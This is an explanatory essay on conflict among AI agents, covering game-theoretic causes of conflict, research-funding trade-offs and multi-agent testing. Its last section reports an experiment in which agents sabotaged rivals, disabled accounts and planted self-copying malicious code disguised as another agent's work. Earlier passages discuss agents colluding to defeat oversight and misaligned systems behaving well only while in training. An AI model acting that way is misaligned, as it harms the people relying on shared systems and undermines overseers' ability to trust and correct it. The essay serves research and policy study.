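# Preventing conflict among AI systems: the case for it, and how to design rules, policing and defence

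## What conflict among AI systems is and why it happens

Conflict among AI systems is the damage that results when AI systems acting for different people, companies or states work against one another. These systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software or machines with little supervision. An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Two shopping agents may haggle over a price, two trading agents may bid for the same shares, and the agents of two rival states may probe each other's networks. In such encounters, an agent can do exactly what its principal wants and still help cause a result that both principals regret.

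Encounters of this kind were rare until recently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, noted that groups of agents already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to commanders in battle, though mostly under tight control. Eighteen months later, the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes the agents' interactions go well.

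### Defining conflict

Game theorists sort encounters by how the parties' goals relate. Sometimes the goals are identical, as when one company sends several agents to do one job. Sometimes they are exactly opposed, as in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Most encounters are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' goals partly overlap and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen but disagree about the price.

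Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that somebody could be made better off without making anybody else worse off. Suppose the agents of two delivery firms share a loading dock with room for 20 lorries a day. If they take turns, each firm unloads 10. If they block each other's lorries, each unloads 4. The second outcome counts as conflict because both firms could have unloaded 10. If one firm unloads 18 lorries and the other 2, the split may be unfair, but it isn't conflict under this definition, because the second firm could unload more only if the first unloaded fewer.

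This definition is broader than ordinary usage, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. It covers lawsuits and wars, but also fishermen who empty a lake and governments that undercut one another's regulations, where nobody need feel any hostility. In one of their examples, AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later, and if every assistant does this, nobody can book a table. The definition is also narrower than ordinary usage in one respect, because it covers waste among the parties but not how they divide what they have. A victim who pays a blackmailer at once has only transferred money, so strictly speaking the outcome may lie on the Pareto frontier and not count as conflict. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless list extortion as a form of conflict, which makes sense for threats that someone eventually carries out.

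### Miscoordination and collusion

Two other failures are easy to confuse with conflict, and they need different remedies. One is miscoordination, in which agents that share a goal fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting an ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path for it in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment is small, and the researchers built the clash of conventions into it, but it shows that agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. The researchers expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating.

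Collusion is unwanted cooperation among agents that harms others. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The study measured margins rather than messages between algorithms, so collusion is an inference, though a strong one. The stations benefited at drivers' expense. Anyone who builds tools to help agents reach agreements therefore has to consider whether the tools will also help them collude.

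Hammond and colleagues think greater capability may solve miscoordination, but they do not expect it to solve conflict or collusion. Both arise from the agents' goals, and a more capable agent may just be better at achieving its goals.

### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

Fighting uses up resources, so if both sides have a fair idea of how a fight would end, they could both do better by agreeing on that result at the outset. States often fail to do this, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could prevent even two clear-headed parties from settling. He set aside leaders who misjudge the harm of war through bias and leaders who enjoy its gains while others suffer, although he thought both important in practice.

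His model works as well for software as for states. Suppose agents A and B contest a block of computing time worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole block with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share of 50 or more, and B will accept any share of 30 or more, which leaves up to 70 for A. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two agents *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

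The width of the range equals the combined cost of fighting, here 20. If fighting cost each side only 1, the range would run from 59 to 61, and a small misunderstanding could lead the parties to make offers outside it. A change in relative strength moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range runs from 70 to 90. B gets a worse deal, but both sides can still find one they prefer to fighting.

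Under this model, the expectation of gain is also not enough to explain why two sides fight, though many people think it is. In the example, A expects to gain 50 by fighting and B expects to gain 30, yet both would do better to settle. Fearon makes a similar complaint about the argument that wars happen because no world government exists to stop them. The lack of such a government explains why the parties are free to fight, but not why they would choose a wasteful way of dividing things over a less wasteful one.

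The result depends on the assumptions that A has some true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided as finely as the parties wish. Fearon explains war by private information that the parties have reason to hide or distort, by promises that nobody can trust, and, with some reluctance, by prizes that cannot be divided.

### Private information

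Suppose that A believes its chance of winning is 0.9, while B correctly puts A's chance at 0.6. A now values a fight at 80 and demands at least that much, but B will still concede no more than 70. The two agents therefore fight, although a deal between 50 and 70 would have left both better off. A can overrate its chance by up to 0.2 and a deal will still be possible, because a deal saves both agents the cost of fighting.

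A mistaken estimate does not fully explain a conflict, because two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. A and B could therefore share what they know, correct A's error and settle. Fearon argues that each side has reasons not to be candid. Each wants peace, but on good terms, so it gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is. If A would lower its demand on hearing that B was determined, B would claim to be determined even if it was not, so A would learn nothing from the claim. Candour can also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a sound plan, but the Russians had no reason to believe what it said about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan would have spoiled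 it.

Actions that involve sacrifice or risk are more convincing than words. A state that mobilises its troops shows resolve because a less resolute state would be afraid to do so. But these actions often make war more likely, so a party may risk a fight in order to be believed.

Uncertainty can produce a fight even when both sides agree on the odds and neither makes a mistake. Suppose, with the original numbers, that A does not know how much a fight would cost B. There is a one in four chance that the cost is 10, in which case B concedes up to 70, and a three in four chance that it is 30, in which case B concedes up to 90. A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 90, it gets 90 three times in four and otherwise a fight worth 50 to A, for an average of 80. Demanding 90 is therefore the better bet, even though it leads to a fight a quarter of the time.

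Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concluded from models of this kind that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The same would apply to AI agents, so an observer could learn little from one peaceful encounter about how often the same pair would fight.

### Promises that nobody can trust

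The parties may know everything about each other and still fail to settle, because one of them would have reason to break the agreement later. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) points out that nothing in this game is hidden, so no amount of communication helps. It would help if one player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

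Fearon describes three situations in which the lack of such promises leads to war. One is a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks by surprise and 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is worth 65 to A, so A must receive at least 65 to leave B alone. A surprise attack is worth 45 to B, so B will concede no more than 55, and no division of the prize keeps both from attacking. Both would do better with a split of 60 to 40 than by attacking at the same moment, which gives A 50 and B 30, but neither can trust the other to honour the split. Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept and so make other problems harder to solve.

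Another is a shift in power. Suppose A and B must divide a prize of 100 today and another of 100 tomorrow, and that a fight today settles both. A would win today with probability 0.4, but tomorrow its chance will be 0.9. By fighting now, B can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If B waits, it can get at most today's 100, because a fight tomorrow will be worth nothing to it and A will be able to take the whole second prize. B therefore attacks. A would rather give B 115 of the total and keep 85, since it can expect only 70 from the fight. But 15 of B's share would fall due tomorrow, when A will have no reason to hand it over. B fights to avoid the settlement it would have to accept once A is stronger, and both sides understand this.

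The last situation arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of strength. Finland refused in 1939 to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Similarly, a software agent that handed over the administrator's password to a shared server as part of a compromise would weaken its position in every later dispute.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

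If either A or B must get everything, there may be no outcome inside the bargaining range. In the example, A would get either 100 or 0, and neither is between 50 and 70. A recent case is an experiment in which Anthropic gave three AI agents the same program to rewrite in three different programming languages.

Fearon accepted that indivisible issues could logically explain conflict, but he rarely found this explanation convincing. Parties can usually pay compensation, bring in another issue, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states treat a matter as indivisible, the reason usually lies in their domestic politics rather than the matter itself.

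Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for the computing time, with a 60% chance for A. Before the draw, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than fighting. But if B loses, it has nothing, while a fight is still worth 30 to it, so only a prior commitment can stop it from fighting. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Powell's version is more useful for designing agents because it directs attention to whether the loser will abide by the result.

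Clifton adds a cause that Fearon's list leaves out. Each side may commit in advance to a demand without knowing what the other has done. If A has committed to accept no less than 65 and B to concede no more than 55, they fight, even though both demands looked reasonable and a deal at 60 was available. Clifton calls this miscoordination, but under Hammond and colleagues' definitions it is conflict, because the agents have different goals. Being better able to make commitments does not remove this problem and may make it worse.

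### What changes when the parties are AI agents

Of the causes of conflict, private information is the most likely to weaken among AI systems. States cannot let rivals inspect their generals' minds, but an agent can hand over logs of its actions, and another agent may be able to read its code. Clifton describes a more careful arrangement for an agent with a weakness to hide, in which each agent copies itself, the copies examine one another, and they report back only what is needed to reach a bargain. If agents can also make disclosure conditional on a promise not to misuse it, then in theory a settlement without waste is always available to them. Code that others can inspect might also make promises more believable, and researchers are actively studying commitment devices of this kind.

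Most of this is still theory. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) observes that schemes that depend on revealing one's source code may be impractical. Disclosure also brings back the problem of trust, because a party that has learned a secret cannot easily promise not to exploit it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that this problem is especially acute among AI agents because they can process and exploit information at scale. Clifton suggests that running expensive simulations of a sufficiently complex agent may be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovarik and colleagues found that the ability to simulate an opponent can restore cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner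 saw both cooperation and deception in games where language-model agents could read each other's programs.

AI agents might become able to do serious damage well before they can reliably inspect each other, and an agent that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind one that does not. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the more general point that bargaining is a distinct skill that does not come automatically with intelligence.

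Other features of AI agents, such as their speed, seem likely to strengthen Fearon's causes. Hammond and colleagues warn that delegating to agents could make conflict emerge faster and on a larger scale. If an attack takes seconds and the victim's principal needs an hour to notice it, the advantage of striking first grows and the range of stable deals shrinks. The range also shrinks where hacking a rival takes almost no resources, because the two sides then lose too little by fighting for a deal to be clearly better for both.

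Copying could make conflict among AI systems more or less likely. Developers can run a trained system as millions of instances, so a principal with money for more machines could multiply its forces very quickly. A similar shift in power made B attack in the two-day example, and this one would be much faster than the growth of an army. But many agents will also meet near-duplicates of themselves. Some decision theorists think this should help, because an agent that expects its twin to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether deployed agents will reason this way is an open question.

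An agent that follows its instructions literally may be the most ordinary danger. Fearon's parties settle because they care about the expense and damage of a fight. An agent told only to obtain the computing time, with no instruction about either, bargains as if both were zero. If A is such an agent, the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 50–70 to 60–70. If B is one as well, only 60 remains, and the slightest disagreement about the odds removes it. An agent that treats anything short of complete success as failure makes a divisible prize indivisible in practice. Training could unintentionally push agents further in this direction. Clifton notes that when developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can get ahead by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponents' scores.

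## Deciding how much attention AI-to-AI conflict deserves

Most work on AI safety concerns a single AI system and the people it serves. The best-known danger is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case, people permanently lose control of such a system. Some researchers think conflict among AI systems deserves equal attention, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

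### Three meanings of equal attention

"Equal attention" may mean that conflict and misalignment are equally large dangers. Leading advocates of work on conflict do not claim this. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) warned that losses from failed bargaining may increase massively as the parties become more capable. He thought this was reason enough for research, but he did not compare those losses with the losses from misalignment. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) assumed that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict were high enough to be worth thinking about, and said they would not argue for that assumption.

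The phrase may also mean that another million dollars would do as much good on one problem as on the other. This could be true even if conflict were the smaller danger, as long as it were easier to reduce. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, makes this kind of argument in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It expects market forces to solve some problems among agents but not others, and it wants charitable money to go to the neglected ones. Hammond and colleagues give this view some support by calling the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Neither work compares the return on this spending with the return on alignment research.

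A more modest meaning is that people must deal with both problems, whichever is larger, because solving one leaves the other in place. Hammond and colleagues defend this position, as do Critch and Krueger (2020) in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival. Critch and Krueger think it is sensible to begin with the relationship between one person and one AI system, but they doubt that solutions with a single overseer will satisfy everyone with a stake in such a powerful technology.

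In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) make the plainest demand for equal effort. They want people to "invest as seriously" in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning individual families of agents. They argue that well-aligned agents can still behave badly as a group, and that some agents in any environment will be badly aligned or not aligned at all. These are good reasons to work on both problems, but they don't show how to divide a budget between them or that the split should be equal.

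### The case for more work on conflict

Agents can fight even when they follow their instructions faithfully, as agents A and B did in the dispute over computing time. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They expect well-aligned agents to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as people. The three agents in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment began to fight within four hours of noticing one another, according to a trade-press report, Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026).

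Competition may also erode good behaviour. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, some out of pity and some for fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, and the next time fewer captains may turn back. Reputation and law help people show some restraint, but neither yet applies much to AI agents. The example covers more than conflict, since the whales suffer most and have no part in the captains' rivalry. But it shows a weakness in aligning one model at a time, because developers of more restrained agents will lose business if customers choose the agents that win.

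Hendrycks (2023) also took an evolutionary view of AI risk. According to Hammond and colleagues, a survey he co-wrote that year sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The survey applies the evolutionary argument mainly to competition among firms and states, and has no separate category for conflict among AI agents. If rivalry among people is the main source of pressure, part of the remedy is to slow the races between developers, and better bargaining between agents would address only the effects of that pressure.

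Advocates also point to how often AI systems are likely to interact with one another. Anthropic's researchers thought it plausible that interactions among agents would come to outnumber those that involve people. Critch and Krueger argue that once one person can delegate a task to an AI system, many others will do the same, so many similar systems will operate side by side. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon deal with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes, however, that most groups of agents currently work for a single principal.

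If AI systems encounter each other often enough, even rare failures will happen regularly. If one encounter in ten million ended in serious damage, a billion encounters a year would produce about a hundred such cases. The number of encounters is still weak evidence of harm on its own, because most will be trivial.

These disputes can harm people who take no part in them. When agents fight over a communications network, everyone who relies on it may lose service, and military systems that escalate a crisis could endanger whole populations. Agents may also target people directly. Hammond and colleagues mention threats to reveal private information extracted by AI surveillance tools, and threats to hack the AI systems that work for a person. They expect this kind of coercion to spread if attacking becomes easier and defending does not.

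Carrying out a threat is usually wasteful for the party that made it, as Clifton notes, because doing harm takes resources and may bring retaliation or legal punishment. A party that wants others to believe its threats therefore has a reason to bind itself to carrying them out. Clifton illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, the driver who keeps going gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. If neither can predict the other, in one equilibrium each drives on one time in ten, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. A driver can do better by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, since the other must then swerve to avoid a crash. But both drivers have an incentive to do this first. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could similarly rush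 to commit to threats before their rivals do.

The most extreme argument concerns human survival. Critch and Krueger note that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature and pressure, while machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Sufficiently powerful AI could therefore make the Earth unlivable as a side effect of other activities, either through one system or through the combined behaviour of many. The argument establishes that this is possible, but its strength depends on whether anyone builds AI that can transform the planet and that no group of people can stop. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be needed for humanity to survive such a technology.

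Clifton argues that catastrophic failures of cooperation could occur among people who use narrow, powerful AI tools, as well as among the general-purpose systems with their own goals that much long-term safety research deals with. Conflict could then be a serious danger even if the most feared kinds of misaligned AI never appear.

The last part of the case is that the problem is neglected. Google DeepMind reports that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with email accounts and long-term storage, finds limited evidence about which failures emerge when such agents operate continuously among people and other agents. Early progress on a neglected problem may be easy, because nobody has tried the obvious ideas.

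Neglect is a weaker argument for giving AI-to-AI conflict more attention than it first appears. Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the rarity of systems in which many agents interact, and it may be sensible to wait until there is more to study. They also note that even single agents present many unsolved problems. Clifton lists political theory, economics, psychology and evolutionary biology among the fields that have long studied cooperation, so researchers have existing work to draw on. The neglected part is applying this knowledge to AI. According to Hammond and colleagues, most research on interacting AI systems had until recently dealt with agents that shared one goal or were pure opponents. Methods for encouraging cooperation between agents with mixed motives had worked in fairly simple simulated games, but researchers had not yet done much to apply them to language-model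 agents.

### When technical work can make a difference

Conflict could be dangerous and neglected, yet there might be nothing useful to do about it. Clifton and colleagues therefore asked when technical work on conflict would achieve something that general work on alignment and capabilities would not. By technical work they mean changes to AI systems themselves, such as training environments that do not reward spite, schemes that let agents audit each other, and methods of learning human preferences that correct for the "fixed-pie error" (the mistaken belief that one side can gain only what the other loses).

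They set out two conditions, each of which can hold in either of two ways:

- **Some AI systems would otherwise fight.** Either the systems do not regard the conflict as costly, so that no available outcome looks better to all of them, or they are capable of waging a costly conflict but not of avoiding it.
- **Alignment does not make the work redundant.** Either systems that try to do what their overseers want can still end up in a conflict that the overseers would reject, or developers can make conflict less likely even among systems that do not try to do what their overseers want.

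Separate work on preventing AI conflict is worthwhile only if both conditions hold. If every system capable of fighting were also able and willing to settle, there would be no conflict to prevent. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary for peace, separate work would add nothing, because alignment would prevent conflict and nothing else could. Even if both conditions hold, the work could still be too expensive or have too little effect to be worthwhile.

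The dispute over computing time shows how a conflict can stop being costly in the agents' own terms. Originally, both agents preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70 to a fight worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If each agent is spiteful and counts every unit the other receives as half a unit lost to itself, the range shrinks to between about 57 and 63. If each counts it as a full unit lost, only a split of 60 to 40 remains, and it is no better than fighting. With any more spite, no split satisfies both. Better communication would not help then, because agents that understood each other perfectly would still prefer to fight.

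Clifton and colleagues consider only conflict that none of the human principals would endorse after proper reflection, which excludes much of what worries other writers. If two rival firms want their agents to sabotage each other, designing better agents won't solve the problem, and laws or penalties are needed to change what the firms want to do. The argument that agents may come into conflict by faithfully serving opposed principals is therefore partly an argument for governance, and a weaker one for technical research.

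### The objection that capable agents will bargain

Optimists think that agents clever enough to do great damage will also be clever enough to avoid it. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance and cooperation, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating. Fearon's model offers some support, since fighting wastes resources that the parties could have shared. Clifton adds that two countries could settle a dispute over territory by drawing lots, with the odds taken from a war simulator they both trust.

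Clifton and colleagues accept that commitment and disclosure can prevent some conflicts. But pressure from rivals and the computation required may keep agents from using these tools in time, and the tools alone cannot remove spite.

Hammond and colleagues add that more capable systems may face harder cooperation problems. They compare this to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

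An optimist can reply that these obstacles are temporary. On this view, the danger lies in a period when agents are strong enough to do harm but not yet good enough at making agreements, and people will still have considerable control over them then. The best response is that choices made in this period may last. Developers under competitive pressure could settle on designs that never become good at disclosure or commitment, or an agent could bind itself to a threat it cannot later withdraw. The optimistic view is therefore a reason to expect less conflict in the long run, but offers little reassurance about the agents companies deploy in the next few years.

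Clifton's agenda acknowledges that conflict would also become less likely if a single actor dominated, at least once that actor's position was secure. Rapid jumps in AI capability might make such dominance more likely than gradual progress would. But the struggle for dominance could be violent, and Clifton warns that efforts to concentrate AI capabilities could feed an arms race. He also doubts that the analysis is simple, because international relations scholars have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

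### The objection that misalignment makes conflict irrelevant

A harder objection is that the outcome depends on alignment, so money for research on conflict would seem to do more good if it went to alignment instead. If powerful AI systems pursue goals that no person chose, peace among them may do people no good, since the systems could divide the world among themselves. If the systems do follow people's intentions, their principals can tell them not to fight.

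Clifton and colleagues answer that aligned systems could still end up in a conflict that their overseers would reject. People might choose a design that cannot solve problems of information and commitment. AI systems could also unintentionally corrupt what people want. For example, an adviser that keeps stressing a rival's hostility might leave its principal eager for a fight that the principal would once have refused. Finally, a catastrophe might prevent overseers from correcting a system that had misunderstood their wishes.

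A defender of the objection can say that a truly aligned system would notice such dangers and consult its overseers before doing anything irreversible. This reply is strong when there is time to consult, but much weaker when a rival may act within seconds. A system that waits for an answer may then lose, and its principal may have told it not to wait. Alignment also doesn't make two principals want the same thing.

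The other part of the objection is that nothing useful can be done once alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues suggest that developers might still influence how willing a misaligned system is to fight. Broad changes to its training might make it less spiteful or less fond of risk. These changes would have to come early, before the system learned to behave well merely because it recognised that it was in training. Even if people had lost control, less spite might still prevent outcomes worse than extinction. They therefore think the case for work on conflict is stronger for people who prioritise s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale.

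Critics reasonably reply that developers who have failed to give a system the goals they intended can hardly be confident of removing one particular bad trait. They add that if developers could train spite out of a system, doing so would be alignment research. The second point seems right, and it complicates the budget question, because some projects could count as either alignment or conflict research. It does not apply to research on how an aligned agent should bargain, which Clifton and colleagues name as one of their two most promising directions. That research is useful mainly if alignment succeeds. The other direction, research on where conflict-seeking preferences come from, might help even if alignment fails.

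### The objection that agents may cooperate against people

Work on conflict could also increase the danger from misalignment. Hammond and colleagues explain that several methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with one another. In adversarial training, for example, developers may use one system to search for another's faults. In some forms of scalable oversight, a system helps people supervise work they could not easily check alone. These safeguards could fail if the two systems agreed to hide problems. Tools that help agents trust each other might make such an agreement easier.

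Clifton and colleagues accept that this possibility belongs in any overall judgement, but leave its analysis to others. They also explain that research on cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate more effectively without making them kinder or otherwise changing their preferences, so agents could use the same skills to collude.

One reply is that companies will give agents these skills anyway, because customers want agents that can negotiate and keep agreements. Charitable research would then add little to the danger of collusion, but it would also add little to the prevention of conflict. A better response is to choose projects that do not make agents generally better at cooperating, such as testing how they behave in disputes, finding out what makes them spiteful, or giving people reliable records of what the agents agree to. Research on mutual trust between agents needs a stronger justification,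 and anyone proposing it should explain who would notice if the agents used that trust against people.

### Where the next grant should go

A grant can do more good when it addresses the smaller of two risks. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is 10% and the risk of an equally bad catastrophe from conflict is 3%. Suppose also that a grant for alignment research would remove 1% of the first risk, and the same sum for research on conflict would remove 5% of the second. With these invented figures, the alignment grant would lower risk by 0.10 percentage points (10% × 1%) and the conflict grant would lower it by 0.15 (3% × 5%), so the conflict grant would do more good.

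The table gives the point at which changing one input, while holding the others fixed, would make the alignment grant the better choice.

| Input | Value in the example | The alignment grant does more good if the value is |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk from conflict | 3% | below 2% |
| Share of that risk that the conflict grant removes | 5% | below 3.3% |
| Risk from misalignment | 10% | above 15% |
| Share of that risk that the alignment grant removes | 1% | above 1.5% |
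| Harm from conflict compared with harm from misalignment | equal | below two-thirds |
| Share of conflict risk that the alignment grant also removes | 0% | above 1.7% |
| Risk of collusion that the conflict grant adds | 0 points | above 0.05 points |

The last two rows quantify the objections. If better alignment would also prevent some conflict, the alignment grant should be credited with both effects. If research on conflict makes collusion easier, a small increase in the risk of collusion is enough to cancel the research's advantage.

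The simple calculation treats the two dangers separately, but preventing conflict may have little value if misalignment causes a catastrophe anyway. Suppose the two risks are independent and a good future requires avoiding both. The chance of a good future is then (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*), where *m* is the risk from misalignment and *c* the risk from conflict. With *m* at 10% and *c* at 3%, the alignment grant raises this chance by 0.097 percentage points and the conflict grant by 0.135. The conflict grant still does more good, but by a smaller margin, and the alignment grant does more once *m* exceeds about 13%. If *m* were 50%, the alignment grant would add 0.485 points and the conflict grant only 0.075. Someone who thinks misalignment is very likely therefore has good reason to put most money into alignment, unless they are mainly concerned with s-risks.

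Even if the next grant should go to work on conflict, that work may not deserve half of the whole budget. Suppose the first conflict grant uses up the easiest ideas, so a second would remove only 3% of the remaining risk. In the simple calculation, the second grant would lower the risk by about 0.09 points, which is less than the 0.10 from alignment. The best plan would then be to give the first grant to conflict and the next to alignment.

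Clifton and colleagues expect serious disagreements in this area to be about quantities, such as the likelihood and scale of different conflicts and the effectiveness of particular projects. They describe the possibilities but do not estimate these quantities. In the example, changing an input by half or less often reverses the ranking, and it is unlikely that anyone could estimate the real values that precisely. The claim that both problems need work is therefore much better supported than any claim about equal returns. This uncertainty is a reason for small early grants, because they can show whether conflict is as easy to reduce as advocates of this work hope.

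### Current funding

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a research funding call worth up to $10 million, together with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

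Under terms published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, exploratory projects and pilot studies can receive up to $300,000, and more ambitious ones between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The full sum would pay for ten projects at the upper limit, or 33 at $300,000 each. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project. Reviewers consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which fits the foundation's argument about gaps in the market. The grants cannot fund lobbying or research focused on advocating specific policies, so campaigns for new laws on agents would need other funding.

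The $10 million call covers the safety of large groups of agents in general, including how they acquire new abilities together and how networks of agents fail, so not all of it should be counted as money for preventing conflict. The priority area closest to conflict covers systems for identity, reputation and commitment, which agents from different organisations could use to deal with one another securely. Another area covers ways to monitor agents and limit collective harm after deployment. The funders have not reserved a fixed share for any of these subjects.

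Smaller sums are available for people entering the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each student $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity, with a deadline of 20 December 2026. It does not cover tuition or living costs.

The priorities of the $10 million call also include realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated workflows involving several organisations. These could help supply the estimates missing from the comparison between grants, starting with how often agents fight when their instructions bring them into competition.

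## Testing whether agents will fight

A conflict test gives two or more agents conflicting tasks and records what they do. Developers publish few such tests. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked for them in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic measures of capability, he found only one test involving several agents.

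### Choices in designing a test

A test measures different things depending on how far the agents' goals clash. If the agents share a goal, it measures coordination. In one such test, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. Groups of 80 agents running two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these became part of the game. Agents running two newer models got more of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files. If the goals partly overlap, as when agents A and B divided computing time, the test measures bargaining. If only one agent can succeed, the test measures whether the others give way, ask a person for help or fight.

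Testers must also decide whether to tell the agents about one another. An agent that doesn't know it has a rival sees only that its work keeps disappearing, and has to guess why. Comparing runs with and without this information would show how much of the fighting comes from misunderstanding.

Agents that can exchange messages can negotiate, but they can also collude, as they did in Anthropic's pricing experiment. Even without a chat channel, agents can communicate by leaving notes in shared files.

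The choice of models matters because copies of one model tend to act alike, so they may find it unusually easy to agree or may all make the same mistake. A group of different models is closer to what an agent would meet on the open internet, but the cause of a fight is harder to identify.

An agent's powers limit the harm it can do. An agent without administrator rights cannot lock another out of a machine, even if it is strongly inclined to. A company checking its own system should therefore test agents with the powers they will have, and then with wider powers in case someone grants those by mistake.

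Finally, testers have to decide when a dispute is over and whether it ended well. Suppose two delivery firms share a loading dock, and one firm's agent locks the other's out of the booking system. The lorries immediately stop blocking each other, but the second firm can't unload anything. A test that recorded only whether the fighting stopped would count this as a success.

### Anthropic's three-agent experiment

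In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which only one of three agents could carry out its instructions. Each run used three copies of one model from Anthropic's Claude family of language models. The copies worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers), and a fourth machine held the server software for a Python program. The researchers told one agent to rewrite the software in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers carried out 120 runs per model and observed each for four hours.

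Every model started a fight. The agents quickly assumed that one another's changes were deliberate obstruction, then sabotaged their rivals and protected their own work. They stopped rival programs, disabled accounts and planted malicious code that copied itself, some of it disguised as another agent's work.

The agents fought before telling one another what they had been asked to do, though they had no obvious reason to hide their instructions. This was a simpler failure of information than the ones Fearon described, in which states hide their strength because revealing it would put them at a disadvantage.

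Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the dispute by removing the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refused to continue |
| Truce | All three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or by another method |
| Not settled | The dispute was still going on when the run ended |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Runs with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens of disputes left unresolved.

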